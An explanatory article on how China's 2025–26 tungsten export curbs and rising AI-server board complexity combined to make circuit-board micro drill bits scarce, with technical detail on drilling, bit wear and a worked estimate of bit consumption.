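# China's tungsten export curbs and the shortage of micro drill bits for AI hardware

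## The reports of November 2026 and what the drill bits are for

A micro drill bit is a rotary cutting tool, usually well under a millimetre in diameter, that bores holes in circuit boards and in the small, dense boards inside chip packages. Its cutting end is made of cemented carbide, a very hard material in which cobalt binds grains of tungsten carbide. China mines about 80% of the world's tungsten ore, according to the Korean news report *수입 막혔다고 '공구 재활용'까지?* (박, 2026). In November 2026, news outlets reported that Chinese limits on tungsten exports had made the bits scarce and expensive, and that this was hurting the production of artificial intelligence (AI) hardware.

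### What the reports claimed

The Russian technology site 3DNews reported on 6 November that China's tungsten curbs had hurt manufacturers in Japan, Taiwan, the United States and Europe, and that the price of micro drill bits had multiplied. 3DNews was relaying reporting from elsewhere, so both claims are second-hand. Other evidence is needed to establish which companies ran short, how far prices rose and over what period. "Multiplied" could describe a price that doubled or one that rose tenfold. The type of bit also matters, because drill makers sell plain bits for simple boards and coated ones for demanding boards, and their prices may not rise together.

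China announced restrictions on tungsten and several other minerals on 4 February 2025, in response to new US tariffs (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). 박 reported that by August 2026, direct Chinese exports to Japan of the main traded tungsten chemical had fallen to almost nothing.

One Japanese case is similar to the November story. 中财网's *中国对日稀有金属钨出口直接归零，日本产业界：实在心急* (2026), a Chinese summary of reports by the Japanese broadcaster NHK, describes a drill manufacturer in Nagano prefecture that could buy only 30% of its usual tungsten. Its suppliers had begun limiting orders in the spring. The company's president said that customers kept ordering but the factory could not make the goods. This is good evidence that a tungsten shortage can stop a drill maker from filling its orders. But the company makes general industrial drills, so we can infer little from its case about how many circuit-board bits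 were missing, or where.

Three weeks after the 3DNews item, *China's AI hardware push is moving beyond GPUs to the PCBs* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) focused on the circuit boards that the bits drill. It reported that AI servers such as Nvidia's Rubin Ultra are pushing boards toward 78 layers of denser material, and that drill bits are wearing out ten times faster than normal. On that account, a factory would need far more bits even if tungsten were plentiful. The article's headline also describes China as racing "to corner the market on copper foil and micro-drill bits", which makes China a seller of the scarce tool as well as the country restricting its raw material.

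Drill bits were one of several items in short supply. In June, *Beyond GPUs* (Chen, 2026) had reported AI-driven shortages across chip materials and components. Makers of power semiconductors, which control and convert electric current, had raised prices, including Infineon in Germany, Texas Instruments in the United States and Yangjie Technology in China. A tungsten shortage would not by itself explain price rises that broad.

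### Circuit boards and vias

A printed circuit board (PCB) is the flat panel that holds a computer's chips and other parts in place and connects them electrically. It consists of alternating layers of insulating material and copper wiring.

The manufacturer starts with laminate, a sheet of resin and glass or quartz cloth with copper foil on its faces. Chemicals etch away most of the copper, leaving a pattern of flat wires. The simplest two-sided boards have wiring only on their two faces. A server board has many more layers, so workers stack etched sheets with partly cured resin between them and press the stack under heat until it sets into a solid panel. Nearly all the wiring layers end up inside the panel.

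Two wires on the same layer of a circuit board cannot cross without touching, so a board with thousands of connections needs several layers of wiring. A signal from a chip on the surface must travel down to its layer, across the board, and back up to its destination. It moves between layers through vias, which are holes plated with copper.

To make a via, a machine first drills a hole in the pressed panel at a programmed position. The heat of drilling smears softened resin over the cut edges of the copper, which would block electrical contact, so chemical baths clean the hole. Another bath then deposits a very thin film of copper on the hole's wall, which is mostly made of resin and glass, which do not conduct. Electroplating thickens that film into a solid copper tube.

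A hole drilled through the panel passes through every layer but has to connect only some of them. The designer controls which layers connect through the copper pattern. On a layer that should join the via, the drill cuts through a small copper pad, and the plating bonds to the pad's exposed edge. On a layer that should stay separate, the designer leaves a ring free of copper around the hole so that the plated tube does not touch that layer's copper.

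The drills have to be thin because a through-hole takes up space on every layer it crosses, including those it does not connect, and all the other wires have to go around it. Halving the diameter reduces the hole's area to a quarter. Thin holes also fit between the closely spaced contacts underneath a large chip, where a wider hole would run into its neighbour.

It also explains why the drilling must be accurate. The bit has to hit each pad inside the panel, where the pads are out of sight. A bit that wanders may miss a pad and leave a connection open, or cut into other copper and cause a short circuit. By this stage the panel already contains most of its layers, so a bad hole can waste materials and work worth much more than the bit.

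The tool looks a little like a sewing needle with a thick handle. The machine grips a shank, commonly about 3 mm across, and the bit narrows from there to a short, fluted cutting section. For the through-holes of a server board, that section is typically a few tenths of a millimetre wide or somewhat less. Jinzhou, a drill maker in Shenzhen, produces bits of 0.01 mm, a fraction of the width of a human hair, according to Longgang Government Online's *0.01mm micro-drills from Longgang power AI revolution* (2026), which describes the company as one of only two in the world able to do so. The source is a district government promoting a local company, and the figure is best read as the smallest size the company can grind, not the size that board factories buy in bulk.

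### Chip substrates

Micro drill bits have a second use, inside the chip package, and this one causes most of the confusion about "chips".

An "AI chip" is usually an assembly of parts. The top layer is silicon, with one or more processors beside stacks of memory. In many AI accelerators (the processors that do most of an AI system's arithmetic), these sit on an interposer, a thin layer, often made of silicon, whose very fine wiring links the processors and memory. Beneath it is the chip substrate, a small, dense circuit board that connects the silicon to the large board below.

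The substrate is needed because an ordinary circuit board cannot carry wiring fine enough to meet the silicon directly. Contacts on the silicon side may be a tenth of a millimetre apart or closer, while the solder joints on a board are more often about a millimetre apart. The substrate spreads the connections out between its upper face, which meets the silicon, and its lower face, which meets the board.

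A typical substrate for a large processor has a stiff core of resin and glass cloth, with thin layers of finer wiring built up on both sides. Signals and power cross the core through holes, which manufacturers commonly drill with micro drill bits. The outer layers are thin enough for a laser to make the holes, and manufacturers do not drill the silicon itself.

| Part | Where it sits in an AI server | How manufacturers usually make its vertical connections |
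|---|---|---|
| Circuit board | In the server's trays, under the chip packages and other parts | Micro drill bits, with lasers for some shallow holes |
| Core of the chip substrate | Inside the package, in the middle of the substrate | Micro drill bits |
| Outer layers of the chip substrate | Inside the package, above and below the core | Lasers |
| Silicon interposer, where there is one | Inside the package, between the chips and the substrate | Plasma etching |
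| Silicon chip | At the top of the package | Plasma etching |

An AI server contains several circuit boards. The accelerators and main processors sit on boards in trays that slide into a rack. Other boards hold the switches that pass data between accelerators. Network cards and power supplies have their own boards, and some designs join the trays with a large board instead of cables. All of these boards need vias, and every large processor package adds a substrate with its own drilled core.

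### Making chips and making what they sit on

The bits drill boards and substrates, not the silicon. Chip factories build transistors and wiring by laying down thin films on a wafer, printing patterns on them with light and etching away the unwanted material. The finest features are tens of nanometres wide or less. A drill bit 0.1 mm (100,000 nanometres) wide would destroy thousands of transistors if it touched the chip.

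Tungsten also enters chips by a separate route, which is easily confused with its use in drill bits in reports about the metal. Chip factories use tungsten hexafluoride (WF6), a gas that reacts with hydrogen on the wafer to deposit solid tungsten, with hydrogen fluoride as a by-product. The tungsten fills tiny vertical connections in the chip. Engineers also call some of these vias, but they aren't drilled and are far smaller than the holes in a circuit board.

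In the summer of 2026, observers worried that the curbs would disrupt chipmaking through this gas. In June, Ma (2026), in *Do China’s export curbs on tungsten threaten Japan’s AI chip supply chain?*, wrote that semiconductor manufacturing widely uses tungsten-based materials and that recent supply constraints had exposed a weakness. A month later, Bazilian, Matisek and Owens (2026), in *China’s Tungsten Controls Expose a Semiconductor Chokepoint*, found that the gas remained available, despite reports that Japanese producers were leaving the business. They still saw a deeper bottleneck in the raw material, partly because a supply takes 18 to 24 months to test and qualify before a chip factory will use it.

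Chinese controls on tungsten can therefore affect AI hardware along two paths that have little in common after the first stages of refining. A shortage of the gas would interrupt work on the wafers, while a shortage of drill bits holds up the parts that come afterwards without affecting the wafers. The supply of one is a poor guide to the supply of the other, so the fact that the gas was still available in July 2026 does not show that board factories had enough drills.

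When headlines about drill bits mention "AI chip production", the phrase has to mean the wider hardware chain, from the substrate in the package to the boards in the rack. This looser usage has some basis, because server makers cannot install a processor without a substrate or use one without a circuit board. A shortage of drill bits could therefore delay deliveries of AI chips even if the chip factories ran at full speed, because there would be too few substrates or boards for the finished silicon.

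### Two explanations for the shortage

One explanation for the shortage is that China's export controls cut the flow of tungsten to toolmakers abroad, who then made fewer bits and charged more for them. The other is that AI demand for thicker boards with more layers uses up bits faster than the drill industry can add machines, regardless of the tungsten supply. Both can be true, and it is unclear how much of the shortage each accounts for.

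Topoint, a Taiwanese maker of circuit-board drills, expected shortages to last through 2026 despite its recent expansion, and attributed them to strong customer demand, Wang and Chen report in *Topoint eyes chip drill shortage as AI boosts PCB, substrate demand*. But it attributed another price increase, planned for the first quarter of 2026, to the rising cost of tungsten carbide, according to Wang and Kuo in *Topoint plans second price hike in 1Q26 as tungsten price rises*. In *Topoint bond deal signals wider supply risk for global AI hardware makers*, Wang attributed a global shortage of advanced coated drills to the thicker circuit boards with more layers that AI computing requires.

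These statements are compatible if demand made the bits scarce and tungsten made them more expensive, though a manufacturer explaining a price rise to its customers has an obvious reason to point to its raw materials. Comparing toolmakers inside and outside China should help more. If export controls are the main cause of the shortage, toolmakers outside China should be short of material while their Chinese competitors have spare capacity. But Longgang Government Online reported that Jinzhou, which is in China, was running its workshops at maximum capacity at the start of March 2026, which looks more like the effect of demand.

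## How a micro drill bit makes a hole and why it wears out

The number of drill bits a circuit-board factory buys depends on how long each one lasts. Most drill 1,000 to 3,000 holes before their cutting edges are too blunt to leave a hole that can be plated well with copper, though some snap sooner.

### The parts of the bit

A micro drill bit is a very small twist drill. Kyocera's *Printed Circuit Board Catalog* (2020) lists bits of many diameters, all 38.1 mm long with a 3.175 mm (eighth-inch) shank for the machine to grip. Only the front few millimetres cut. Most makers therefore weld a carbide head to a steel shank, which saves tungsten, according to *A review on the balancing design of micro drills* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023).

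The cutting section usually has two spiral grooves, called flutes, that carry the cut material, or swarf, up and out of the hole. The solid core between the flutes is the web. At the tip, two cutting edges slope back from a short central ridge called the chisel edge. The angle between the cutting edges, called the point angle, is 130° on most of Kyocera's small bits and 165° on its widest ones.

The chisel edge turns on the spot and pushes material aside, hardly cutting it. In glass-reinforced plastic, it accounts for more than 70% of the force along the bit's axis, according to research that Huang and colleagues cite.

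Circuit-board bits are usually 0.1 to 1.0 mm in diameter, and they drill holes 10 to 20 times as deep as they are wide. This ratio of depth or length to diameter is called the aspect ratio. The flutes must be longer than the hole is deep so that the swarf can escape, so they have a higher aspect ratio than the hole. In one Kyocera series, the 0.10 mm bits have flutes of 2.0 or 2.5 mm and the 0.30 mm bits have flutes of 5.5 or 7.0 mm, which gives aspect ratios of 18 to 25.

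### One drilling cycle

Before drilling, workers pin one or more panels into a stack, often with a thin aluminium sheet on top and a board of hard phenolic resin underneath. The bit starts in the aluminium, which helps stop the tip from skidding and reduces burrs (ragged lips of copper) on the top panel. The backing board lets the bit pass through the lowest panel without hitting the machine's table.

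The machine then moves the spindle, the fast-turning shaft that holds the bit, to where the first hole will go. A ring called the pressure foot comes down around the bit and clamps the stack. Union Tool, a Japanese maker of circuit-board drills, recommends a clamping force of about 100 to 150 newtons, roughly the weight of 10 to 15 kg. The spinning bit descends at a steady rate, and its edges shave material from the bottom of the hole. The flutes lift the swarf to the surface, where a vacuum removes it. Swarf clogs the flutes if the suction is too weak, but suction that is too strong lifts the aluminium sheet and lets swarf get underneath, which throws the bit off centre.

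The bit stops a short way into the backing board. Union Tool's *Package Substrate / Double sided & 4-layer*, a table of machine settings for thin chip substrates, lists a depth of 0.2 mm for a 0.2 mm bit. A shallower stroke might not go all the way through the last panel, and a deeper one makes the hole less accurate and the bit more likely to break. The machine then pulls the bit out about ten times as fast as it went in and moves to the next position.

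The machine can drill deep holes in stages, withdrawing the bit after each one to clear the swarf. For holes with an aspect ratio above 15, Kyocera sells short, stiff pilot bits that start the hole in the right place before a longer bit finishes it.

Each stroke counts as one "hit". When a bit reaches a preset number of hits, the machine swaps it for another. The factory then discards the worn bit or has its tip reground. One hit makes a hole in every panel of the stack, so the number of bits that a job uses up is:

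bits = (holes per panel × number of panels) ÷ (hits per bit × panels per stack)

Suppose a panel has 20,000 holes and a bit lasts 2,000 hits. Drilling panels one at a time takes ten bits per panel, while drilling them in stacks of four takes two and a half. Thicker panels have to be drilled in shorter stacks. For a 0.2 mm bit, Union Tool suggests stacking six to ten panels if each is 0.1 mm thick, but only three or four at 0.4 mm. *Automotive PWB / Double sided to 8-layer*, the company's equivalent table for car electronics, recommends drilling 1.6 mm boards one at a time.

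### Why the spindle turns so fast

The cutting speed is how fast the outer corner of the bit moves through the material. Union Tool's *Drilling Parameters* has the formula:

V = π × D × N ÷ 1,000

Here V is the cutting speed in metres per minute, D is the diameter in millimetres and N is the rotation rate in revolutions per minute (rpm). A second formula gives the feed per revolution, the distance that the bit advances in one turn:

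f = F ÷ N × 1,000,000

F is the downward speed in metres per minute, and f comes out in micrometres (µm, thousandths of a millimetre).

Union Tool recommends spinning a 0.2 mm bit at 250,000 rpm in a thin substrate, which is more than 4,000 turns a second. The cutting speed is 157 metres per minute (π × 0.2 mm × 250,000 rpm). The bit descends at 2.40 metres per minute (40 mm per second), so it advances 9.6 µm per turn. A stack of three 0.4 mm panels and 0.2 mm of backing board is 1.4 mm deep, not counting the aluminium sheet. The bit drills through this stack in 0.035 seconds, or about 146 turns.

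A bit 10 mm wide would reach the same cutting speed at only 5,000 rpm, because its outer corner travels fifty times as far in each turn. If the 0.2 mm bit also turned at 5,000 rpm and kept its feed of 9.6 µm per turn, every hole would take fifty times as long, a serious delay on a panel with tens of thousands of holes. To keep descending at 40 mm per second, the bit would have to advance 480 µm per turn, more than twice its own diameter, and it would snap.

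These are Union Tool's settings for four sizes of bit in thin substrates:

| Diameter | Rotation rate | Cutting speed | Feed per revolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 mm | 300,000 rpm | 94 m/min | 5 µm |
| 0.2 mm | 250,000 rpm | 157 m/min | 10 µm |
| 0.4 mm | 120,000 rpm | 151 m/min | 17 µm |
| 1.0 mm | 45,000 rpm | 141 m/min | 20 µm |

The cutting speed stays near 150 metres per minute for the three larger sizes but drops for the smallest, because the table assumes a spindle that cannot exceed 300,000 rpm. A 0.1 mm bit would need 500,000 rpm to match the cutting speed of the 0.2 mm bit. The table dates from 2005, but the fastest circuit-board spindles that Huang and colleagues mention in 2023 reach only 350,000 rpm, so the thinnest bits still cut more slowly than their makers would probably like.

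The rotation rate and the feed per turn can each be set too high or too low. Union Tool warns that rotating the bit too slowly causes frictional heat and rotating it too fast increases the load on it. A high feed per turn clogs the flutes with swarf, while a low feed wears the edges out sooner because they rub in the hole for more turns than necessary.

### How the edges wear

The two cutting edges share the feed, so in the worked example each one removes a layer less than 5 µm thick. *Cutting edge preparation of microdrills by shear thickening polishing* (Wang, Ke and colleagues, 2024) reports that the edges of new 0.4 mm bits are already rounded, with a radius of about 3.2 µm. After only a few micrometres of wear, the edge radius is larger than the thickness of the layer, and the edge then pushes and tears the material as much as it cuts.

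Most of the wear is abrasion. Broken glass fibres and hard filler particles in the resin scrape the bit and rub away its cobalt binder. The resin also contributes in two other ways, according to experiments that Huang and colleagues review. When it gets hot enough to decompose, its products may react with the cobalt. At lower temperatures, it softens and sticks to the bit along with glass and filler, which increases friction and heat. Wear is heaviest at the outer corners, which move fastest.

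Copper is much softer than glass, but it adds to the load on the bit. Union Tool advises factories to drill lower stacks of boards and make fewer holes with each bit when the boards have many or thick copper layers. Some laminates are also more abrasive than others, and the grades used in AI servers are among the hardest on bits.

### What a worn bit does to the hole

A sharp edge shears through glass fibres, but a blunt one bends them until they break and fall out, leaving notches in the wall of the hole. Heat makes this worse because the resin expands into the bit's path, the bit cuts away its surface, and the remaining resin shrinks back as it cools.

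A blunt edge also squeezes the copper layers sideways, so the rim of each layer swells where it meets the hole. Engineers call this a nail head because it looks like one in cross-section. They measure it by dividing the thickness of the swollen rim by the layer's original thickness. A ratio below 1.5 is generally acceptable, according to Wang and colleagues, and a larger one could damage the insulation between layers.

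Worn bits also smear more resin over the copper, and they drill slightly narrow holes because the bits have lost width. A dull point slides across the surface before it starts cutting, so the hole ends up off its pad.

A gouge in the wall of a drilled hole can cause defects in the copper plated over it, according to *Trouble in Your Tank*, a PCB007 Magazine column for board manufacturers. The first thin film of copper may fail to cover the gouge. Even if it does, the next layer, which is meant to be thicker, can come out thin there or fold over itself. During soldering, gas may burst through the weak spot, or the connection may break. Many such boards pass their electrical test when bare and fail only after expensive components have been mounted on them, so it is usually cheaper to discard a bit that could have drilled more holes than to risk a bad wall.

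### Tests of drill life

Grinding leaves tiny burrs and chips along a new bit's cutting edge, and wear can start from them. Wang and colleagues tested whether bits last longer if the edge is blunted very slightly before use. They polished 0.4 mm bits from Jinzhou, the Shenzhen drill maker, in a slurry of diamond grit for 0, 5, 10 or 15 minutes, which gave edge radii of 3.2, 3.8, 4.9 and 5.6 µm. Each bit then drilled 2,000 holes through stacks of three glass-reinforced laminates at 115,000 rpm and 35 mm per second. They ran every group at least three times.

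The bits polished for five minutes wore least. Polishing improved the accuracy of hole positions by 20%, reduced nail heads by 33% and made the walls 19% less rough. Longer polishing left the edge too blunt, and wear increased again. After 2,000 holes, only the five-minute group still had nail heads below the 1.5 limit.

So the ordinary bits were still in one piece after 2,000 holes but no longer met that standard. Poor settings were probably not to blame, since one author worked for Jinzhou, which also supplied the drilling settings. But the researchers reported wear only at the end of each run, so we can't tell at which hole the ordinary bits stopped meeting the standard.

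Kyocera has published its own tests of 0.25 mm bits. In ten-layer boards about 1.6 mm thick, stacked two high, its bits averaged 9,961 hits in a test that stopped at 10,000, while a competitor's broke after an average of 1,957. In a separate comparison of hole quality after 1,500 hits, the competitor's bits left walls about four times as rough. The results deserve some suspicion because Kyocera sells the bits and didn't name the competitor, but they suggest that a well-designed bit can last thousands of hits beyond the point at which most factories would retire it.

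Published figures for normal drill life disagree, even about which sizes last longest. A toolmaker's figures in Huang and colleagues' review fall from 3,000 holes for the thinnest circuit-board bits to 1,000 for bits wider than 0.45 mm. Union Tool's substrate table shows the opposite trend, with 1,000 to 2,000 hits for bits up to 0.3 mm and 2,000 to 3,000 for most larger ones. *Experimental study on micro-drills wear during high speed of drilling IC substrate* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2014) supports Union Tool's ordering, finding that the smaller of two otherwise identical bits wore more severely when drilling chip substrates. A workshop at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, makes detectors from circuit-board materials and changes its drills after roughly 1,000 holes, according to *Characterisation of Thick Gaseous Electron Multipliers as charge readout* (2025).

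I do not expect these numbers to agree, because a hit limit is a choice that depends on the board and the required hole quality.

Union Tool describes its figures as a guide and tells factories to set the limit by inspecting their holes. Stokel-Walker's report that AI boards wear out bits ten times faster than normal also needs caution, because the figure means little without the bit diameter, the laminate and the normal drill life.

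### Why thin, long bits bend and break

Union Tool distinguishes two kinds of breakage. A sideways force bends the bit until it snaps at the end of the flutes, near the shank. Too much torque twists it apart, usually around the middle of the flutes.

Bending often begins at the surface, when the tip skids or the spindle wobbles. Union Tool recommends keeping the wobble below 10 µm, and preferably below 5 µm for bits thinner than 0.3 mm. Twisting more often results from clogged flutes. Huang and colleagues cite a calculation that swarf fills nearly 70% of a flute's cross-section even in normal drilling. Once softened resin sticks in the flute, friction rises, the hole gets hotter and more resin softens.

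The standard formula for a rod clamped at one end shows why thin bits bend so easily. If we treat the fluted section as a solid round rod, its stiffness is:

k = 3π × E × D⁴ ÷ (64 × L³)

Here k is the sideways force needed per unit of movement at the tip, E is the stiffness of the material, D is the diameter and L is the length. Halving the diameter cuts k to a sixteenth, and doubling the length cuts it to an eighth. A real bit bends more than the formula predicts, because the flutes remove much of the rod, but bits of the same shape follow the same rule.

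Cemented carbide is about three times as stiff as steel, with a Young's modulus of roughly 600 gigapascals. Even so, a sideways force equal to the weight of 10 grams would move the tip of a 0.2 mm carbide bit with 4 mm flutes by about 45 µm, almost a quarter of the bit's width. Longer flutes make a bit less stiff. In the Kyocera series, a 0.30 mm bit with 7.0 mm flutes is half as stiff as one with 5.5 mm flutes. A thicker board needs longer flutes, so it is harder to drill even if the laminate and the hole diameter stay the same.

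A thinner bit is also much weaker. The torque a rod can bear before it breaks is proportional to the cube of its diameter, so a bit half as wide can take only an eighth as much. This helps explain why the recommended feed drops from 17 µm per turn for a 0.4 mm bit to 5 µm for a 0.1 mm one.

Toolmakers can stiffen a bit by thickening its web, but a thicker web leaves less space for swarf and makes clogging more likely. The hole fixes the bit's diameter and length, and the need to clear swarf limits how thick the web can be, so much of the remaining scope for improvement lies in the carbide.

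### Why the carbide has to be fine-grained

Finer grains make carbide harder and stronger but not much stiffer, so a bit keeps its edge longer and can bend further before it snaps. Carbide is brittle, and a crack usually starts at a flaw such as a pore or an unusually large grain. A flaw 5 µm across matters little in a 10 mm drill, but it is a twentieth of the width of a 0.1 mm bit. It is also larger than the radius of a new cutting edge, so a grain of that size would leave a serious notch in the edge if it fell out.

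Carbide becomes markedly harder, stronger and tougher once its grains are smaller than 500 nanometres, according to Huang and colleagues. They put the usual grain size for ultra-fine carbide at 200 nanometres and the smallest on the market at 90.

The amount of cobalt must also suit the grain size. Too much cobalt reduces wear resistance, and too little leaves the bit brittle. The Jinzhou bits used in *Deposition of Diamond Coatings on Ultrathin Microdrills for PCB Board Drilling* (Zhou, Handschuh-Wang and Wang, 2024) contained 6% cobalt at a diameter of 0.8 mm and 8% at 0.125 mm. To prepare the thinner bits for a diamond coating, the researchers etched them first with an alkali that attacks the carbide and then for 15 seconds with an acid that dissolves the cobalt. They tested the bits' strength by clamping the shank and pushing on the flutes until the bits broke, and the acid had weakened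 them far more than the alkali had.

A maker of thin bits who runs short of fine-grained rod therefore cannot fall back on the coarser carbide that goes into larger tools.

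## Why circuit boards for AI servers use up more drill bits

A circuit board for an AI server has more holes than an older server board, needs more than one bit for many of them, and wears each bit out sooner. These three effects multiply together, as the Chinese financial site 中财网's *AI算力爆发 PCB设备耗材量价齐升* (2026) points out in its summary of a broker's note. Several published figures for these effects come from companies that sell the bits or from brokers who recommend those companies' shares.

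### Layer counts

A conventional server board commonly has 12 to 16 copper layers. For AI servers, 中财网 gives 20 to 30. *AI算力拉动PCB钻针量价齐升* (2026), also from 中财网 but summarising a different note, gives 24 to 40, a range that investors' articles associate with Nvidia's GB200 generation. By September 2026 the trade press was reporting a move to 52 layers (e.g. Wang, 2026, *Taiwan CCL makers ride Nvidia's M9 shift*). The highest figure is 78 layers, which Stokel-Walker mentions for Rubin Ultra.

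The figure of 78 layers probably describes a backplane, an unusual kind of large board that trays plug into directly so that the rack needs fewer copper cables. A broker's report, *持续迭代！PCB 行业受益 AI 高速增长* (2025), associates layer counts above 70 with backplanes. Each of Nvidia's planned NVL576 racks would have four of them, worth 800,000 to 1 million yuan in total. The boards inside the trays have fewer layers, so applying the figure of 78 to a whole server would overestimate the drilling.

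The backplanes may also arrive late. In July 2026, the analyst firm SemiAnalysis said problems with them had delayed the rack, called Kyber, to 2028 (James, 2026, *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*). Nvidia denied any change to its plans (Li, 2026, *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline*). But even Nvidia's schedule had Rubin Ultra shipping no earlier than 2027, so 78-layer boards can't explain much of a shortage in November 2026.

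A through-hole crosses every layer, so adding layers makes each hole deeper but does not by itself add holes. Suppose each layer adds 0.1 mm. A 16-layer board is then 1.6 mm thick, a 40-layer board 4 mm and a 78-layer board nearly 8 mm. A hole 0.25 mm wide has an aspect ratio (depth divided by width) of about 6 in the 16-layer board, 16 in the 40-layer board and 31 in the 78-layer board.

The flutes have to be longer still. Guangdong Dtech Technology, the largest maker of circuit-board bits, already mass-produces bits with aspect ratios above 40 and has developed a way to make bits with ratios above 60, according to its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026).

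Deeper holes also wear out a bit sooner, because it cuts through more glass in each one. If wear depended only on the total depth drilled, a bit that lasted 1,000 holes in the 1.6 mm board would last 400 in the 4 mm board, even if both used the same laminate.

### More connections, so more holes

The number of holes depends on how many connections change layers. An accelerator has thousands of contacts on its underside. Its fast signals travel on pairs of wires, and designers shield each pair with grounded vias beside it. A processor that draws a kilowatt or more also needs many parallel vias to carry the current.

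AI servers also contain more boards. *中信建投：AI PCB需求放量、高阶升级趋势明确*, a CSC Securities note (许, 籍 and 乔, 2026), attributes this to the move from servers built around ordinary processors to clusters of accelerators, which it says increases both the amount of board used and its complexity.

Hole counts are hard to find. *一根“绣花针”，打开百亿AI市场* (2026), from the Chinese state broadcaster's business channel 央视财经, mentions only "thousands" of holes per board, which would be true of many older boards too. Lasers make some of the shallow holes in the densest boards, so the number of vias can rise faster than the number of holes that need a bit.

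### Several bits for one hole

Drilling a deep hole with a pilot bit and then longer bits wears every bit used, so a hole that takes three bits adds one hit to each. Using a single bit and pulling it out several times to clear the swarf takes longer but doesn't need extra bits.

Many holes for fast signals need another bit after plating. A signal that enters a via at the top of a board and leaves on the tenth layer uses only the upper part of the copper tube. The unused part below, called a stub, is a dead end. Some of the signal travels down it, reflects off the end and comes back out of step with the rest. The two cancel most strongly when the stub is a quarter of a wavelength long, which happens at this frequency:

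f = c ÷ (4 × L × √Dk)

Here c is the speed of light, L is the length of the stub and Dk is the dielectric constant, which measures how much the insulating material slows the signal. The newest links carry 224 gigabits per second, usually two bits at a time, which puts the top of the signal's main frequency range at 56 gigahertz (GHz). If Dk is 3.0, a stub 0.77 mm long cancels a signal at that frequency. A 4 mm board can easily have longer stubs.

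Factories therefore drill out most of the stub with a bit slightly wider than the hole, a step called back-drilling. The extra bit has to stop before it reaches the connection, to avoid cutting it. DIGITIMES's *AI伺服器用PCB規格升級 帶動高階背鑽機需求爆發* (2026) reports that upgrades to AI server boards have sharply increased demand for advanced back-drilling machines.

### Harder laminates

The insulating material absorbs part of a signal's energy, and it absorbs more at higher frequencies. Engineers estimate this loss, in decibels (dB) per metre, as:

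loss ≈ 91 × f × √Dk × Df

Here f is the frequency in GHz, and Df is the dissipation factor, which determines how much of the signal's energy the material turns into heat. Ordinary glass-reinforced laminate has a Dk of about 4.2 and a Df of about 0.02. At 56 GHz, a signal in this laminate loses about 209 dB per metre, so only about one part in 15,000 of its power is left after 20 cm. *持续迭代！PCB 行业受益 AI 高速增长* gives limits of 3.0 for Dk and 0.002 for Df in some of the most demanding uses. In a material at those limits, about 44% of the power would remain after the same distance. The copper causes further losses, but the loss in the ordinary laminate alone would leave the signal too weak for any receiver to recover.

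M8 and M9 are among the highest grades of high-speed laminate, and the labels began as Panasonic product names. To carry 224 gigabits per second, boards need M9 resin or PTFE (the polymer in non-stick pans), very smooth copper foil and low-loss quartz cloth, according to 陈 and 解 (2025) in the Soochow Securities report *AI 驱动 PCB 全面升级*. Quartz cloth is almost pure silica, compared with a little more than half for ordinary glass cloth, so it absorbs less of the signal but is harder and wears the bit faster. Some M9 boards also contain ceramic, and Guangdong Dtech Technology has begun supplying small batches of diamond-coated bits for them.

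How far drill life falls is much less clear. Chinese investment articles say that a bit lasts about 1,000 holes in ordinary boards but only 200 to 300 in the newest ones. 中财网 agrees that M8 and M9 greatly shorten drill life but gives no number. Stokel-Walker reports that bits wear out ten times faster, which may describe the same 200 to 300 holes, because manufacturers' figures for ordinary boards range from 1,000 to 3,000. A fall to 200 to 300 holes is a three- to fivefold drop from 1,000, but about a tenfold drop from 2,000 to 3,000.

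Some of the drop may also come from the thickness of the boards. If a bit lasts 1,000 holes in a 1.6 mm board and 250 in a 4 mm one, the holes in the thicker board are 2.5 times as deep, which could explain the fall from 1,000 to 400. The harder laminate would then explain only the fall from 400 to 250. A fair test of the laminate would use the same type of bit in boards of equal thickness.

### A worked example

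For one board drilled on its own, the formula for bits used needs only one new term, the number of bits per hole:

bits used = holes × bits per hole ÷ drill life

Drilling boards in a stack divides the result by the number of boards, but a factory would normally drill a 4 mm board alone because it is so thick.

The numbers below are illustrative. The drill lives come from the investment articles, and the other inputs are assumptions. The figure for the newest boards, 250, is the middle of the articles' range.

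| | Older server board | AI server board | Effect on bits used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holes per board | 10,000 | 20,000 | × 2 |
| Bits per hole, on average | 1 | 2 | × 2 |
| Drill life | 1,000 holes | 250 holes | × 4 |
| Boards per stack | 2 | 1 | × 2 |
| **Bits used per board** | **5** | **160** | **× 32** |

Drill life has the largest effect here. If bits also lasted 1,000 holes in the AI board, it would use 40 of them instead of 160, while undoing any one of the other changes would only reduce the total to 80. The total is also sensitive to the exact drill life. The AI board would use 133 bits if each lasted 300 holes, 200 bits at 200 holes and 400 bits at 100 holes.

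The largest factor in the calculation is also one of the least certain. The example probably overstates the difference, because when two bits share a deep hole, each cuts only part of it and should last longer than a bit that drills the whole depth. The effect of stacking also has a limit, since a factory that already drills boards one at a time cannot make the stack any shorter.

中财网 reports brokers' forecasts that AI servers will need 800 million bits in 2026 and 3.92 billion in 2030, while server shipments grow from 3.1 million to 6.5 million. That works out to about 260 bits per server in 2026 and 600 in 2030. A server with two boards like the one in the example would use 320, which is somewhat high for 2026 but plausible.

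### How much comes from more servers

In that forecast, the number of servers and the number of drill bits used per server both roughly double between 2026 and 2030. The growth in drill bit use therefore comes about equally from building more servers and from making their boards harder to drill.

Over a single year, the number of servers explains less of the growth in demand for drill bits. 中财网 reports that AI server shipments should grow by 28.3% in 2026, compared with 12.8% for all servers. But Guangdong Dtech Technology's revenue from cutting tools, mostly bits and milling cutters for circuit boards, rose by 114.5% in the first half of the year, which the company attributes to demand for AI computing.

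Higher prices account for part of Dtech's revenue growth. *钻针，涨价预期升温* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news agency Cailianshe, cites an industry source's estimate that bit prices had recently risen by 10% to 20%, and by more than 30% for some products. Dtech also sold a larger share of expensive bits. Bits of 0.2 mm or less made up about a third of its sales in the half-year, and coated bits about half. Dtech's revenue more than doubled, so even if its prices rose by 20%, larger volumes and more expensive products would still account for an increase of nearly 80%.

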